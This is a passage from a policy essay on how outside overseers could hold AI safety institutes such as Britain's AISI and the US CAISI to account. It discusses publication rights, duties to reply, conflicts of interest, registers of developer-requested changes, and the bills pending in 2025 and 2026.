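A better rule would let the overseers publish unless a third party, such as a judge or an official cleared to see the material, found within ten working days that a particular passage was dangerous. The overseers could always state how many passages they had removed, at whose request, and whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion. Delay could also defeat the right to publish, and the short time limit is meant to prevent that.

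### A reply with reasons

A duty to reply would be most useful for decisions that otherwise leave no record. If overseers asked why the institute deleted the success rates, it would have to give a reason, and saying that the developer was right about access would not explain why it deleted all the figures. An institute that had made an honest correction could quickly show this, while a dishonest one would have to mislead its overseers in writing, which most officials would be reluctant to do.

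A prompt reply can contain almost nothing. In September 2026 Byrne wrote to the AI minister, Narayan, about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan answered in a week, welcomed the committee's work, and promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan 2026). It is hard to imagine a future decision that would contradict that letter. An institute could similarly reply that it "takes developers' views into account while maintaining the independence of its findings".

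Overseers should ask questions that have definite answers, such as whether the developer requested a change, which figures the institute removed, and who approved the removal. They should also be able to publish the replies, because the institute risks little by giving a weak explanation that nobody else will read.

The deadline for replying to overseers should depend on the decision. The 45 days allowed for replies to the nuclear weapons safety board would be too long for a model due for release in three weeks. Ten working days seems reasonable for a pending test, and two months for a general policy. A small institute would find these deadlines burdensome if its overseers wrote to it constantly, so it might be sensible to limit them to a dozen or so formal questions a year, which would also make them choose the questions that matter.

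### Binding power over conflicts of interest

The case for binding power is strongest where an institute's leaders are badly placed to judge for themselves. They may be friends with a colleague who has a conflict of interest, or be hoping for a similar job. Deciding whether an official should work on a test also takes much less technical knowledge than deciding whether a model is dangerous, and does not require a value judgment about how much risk society should accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide how much risk to accept. This is a good reason not to let unelected overseers control the institute's findings.

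Britain mostly relies on disclosure to handle conflicts of interest. For example, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists the interests of AISI's chair. Disclosure tells people about a conflict but doesn't remove it. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the minister. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, or stepping aside from particular decisions. An overseer with binding power could have decided whether Clifford's was.

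Not every outside post is a conflict of interest. In September 2026 AISI's technology chief, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Rules on outside posts should treat a university fellowship differently from a job with a developer whose models AISI tests.

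Strict rules could make recruitment harder. AISI already pays less than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If it barred its testers from joining a developer for two years after they left, some of the best candidates would not apply, and weaker testers might do more harm than ones with conflicts of interest. I would start with milder rules that require staff to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and to stop working on its models until the talks end.

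In the example, the overseers would order the official to withdraw, and a colleague would review the report again. This helps only if the overseers know about the job talks, so the obvious way to evade the rule is to hide the conflict. The colleague may also soften the report because the institute still wants access to the next model. Binding power over conflicts of interest removes one bad motive but doesn't reduce the institute's dependence on developers.

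An institute could also lobby for a narrow definition of a conflict, or ask ministers to appoint lenient overseers. In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce or the President would probably keep some control over the overseers anyway, because of the constitutional limit on binding power.

### Access to drafts and letters

All of these designs except advice alone require overseers to know that the draft differed from the final report. They can't publish a change they haven't seen, or ask a specific question about it. The institute should therefore keep a register of every change a developer requests to a report, with the reason and the outcome, and let the overseers inspect it at any time. It should keep a similar list of the models it considered testing but did not test.

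These registers would cost little and would let others check some of the decisions the institute makes in private. Staff might respond by discussing sensitive changes by telephone. But overseers who can compare the draft with the final report will see that the figures were removed, even if nobody wrote down why.

### Would oversight slow the institutes or drive developers away?

Oversight takes money and staff time from testing. By GAO's figures, the average federal advisory committee cost about $390,000 in fiscal 2019. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call (2026), so an average committee would have used about 4% of that. This is affordable but not trivial for an institute that competes with AI companies for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, though they are worried about new missions rather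 than new overseers.

The greater fear is that developers will stop sharing models if outsiders can read their letters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri come close to this argument when they write that AISI can no longer take developers' goodwill for granted. But the interruption to model access in September 2026 came from the White House and had nothing to do with oversight of AISI. It shows that access is fragile, but we don't yet know whether oversight would disrupt it.

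Overseers could be worth having even if they led developers to withhold some models from testing. Suppose an institute without overseers tests 20 models a year and softens six of the reports, which leaves 14 frank ones. With overseers, developers withhold two models and the institute softens two of the remaining 18 reports, so the public gets 16 frank reports from fewer tests. The conclusion that the public is better off would be wrong if the two withheld models were the most dangerous, which they might be, since a developer with something to hide has the most reason to withdraw.

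Developers also have reasons to stay. A favourable report from an institute is worth more if readers know that the developer could not have dictated it. Burnham also told MPs that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, and that some people in the industry had called for governments to intervene. They presumably meant rules for AI rather than a panel reading AISI's correspondence, but their calls suggest that the industry is unlikely to leave at the first sign of scrutiny.

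The fear would largely disappear if the law required developers to give access. Until then, overseers should keep developers' technical secrets confidential and focus on the institute's conduct.

### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most current proposals concern the institutes' power over developers, and say much less about who should oversee the institutes.

In Britain, the business committee wants the government to fill ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting or power to halt deployment. It published its report on November 18, 2026, so the government should reply by mid-January. Burnham has endorsed independent verification of developers' safety work, possibly by experts placed inside the companies, but as a principle for international talks, not as a bill.

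Campaigners and researchers had already made related proposals. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed in 2025 that AISI itself should become an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, favours a flexible regulator that works from broad principles. The Tony Blair Institute is more cautious, accepting that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for advanced AI but noting a debate about whether to create one soon or wait until safety standards and the science of AI risk have matured.

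The UK government once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By October 2026, it had still not introduced the law on powerful AI models that Labour promised in 2024 (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should instead rely less on early access and help build a British industry of private AI auditors.

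In June 2026, the US House science committee voted unanimously for the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year, less than the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, wanted. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own bill in February (US Senate, 2026).

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a more ambitious bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have CAISI certify private organisations to audit large AI developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also authorise $100 million for CAISI. But the draft would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI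 the AI agency we need*. Any of these bills not passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will lapse.

If such proposals become law, the institutes will be more like the FDA and the EPA. An auditor that CAISI refused to certify would have a formal decision to challenge and a financial reason to do so. A developer that AISI could compel to hand over a model might also go to court. Courts could then enforce a duty to explain, at least when the institute had been too harsh. They would help less when it had been too lenient, because a company that benefited from a softened report would have no reason to sue. Legislators who give an institute power over developers should therefore create the publication right and the registers in the same law.
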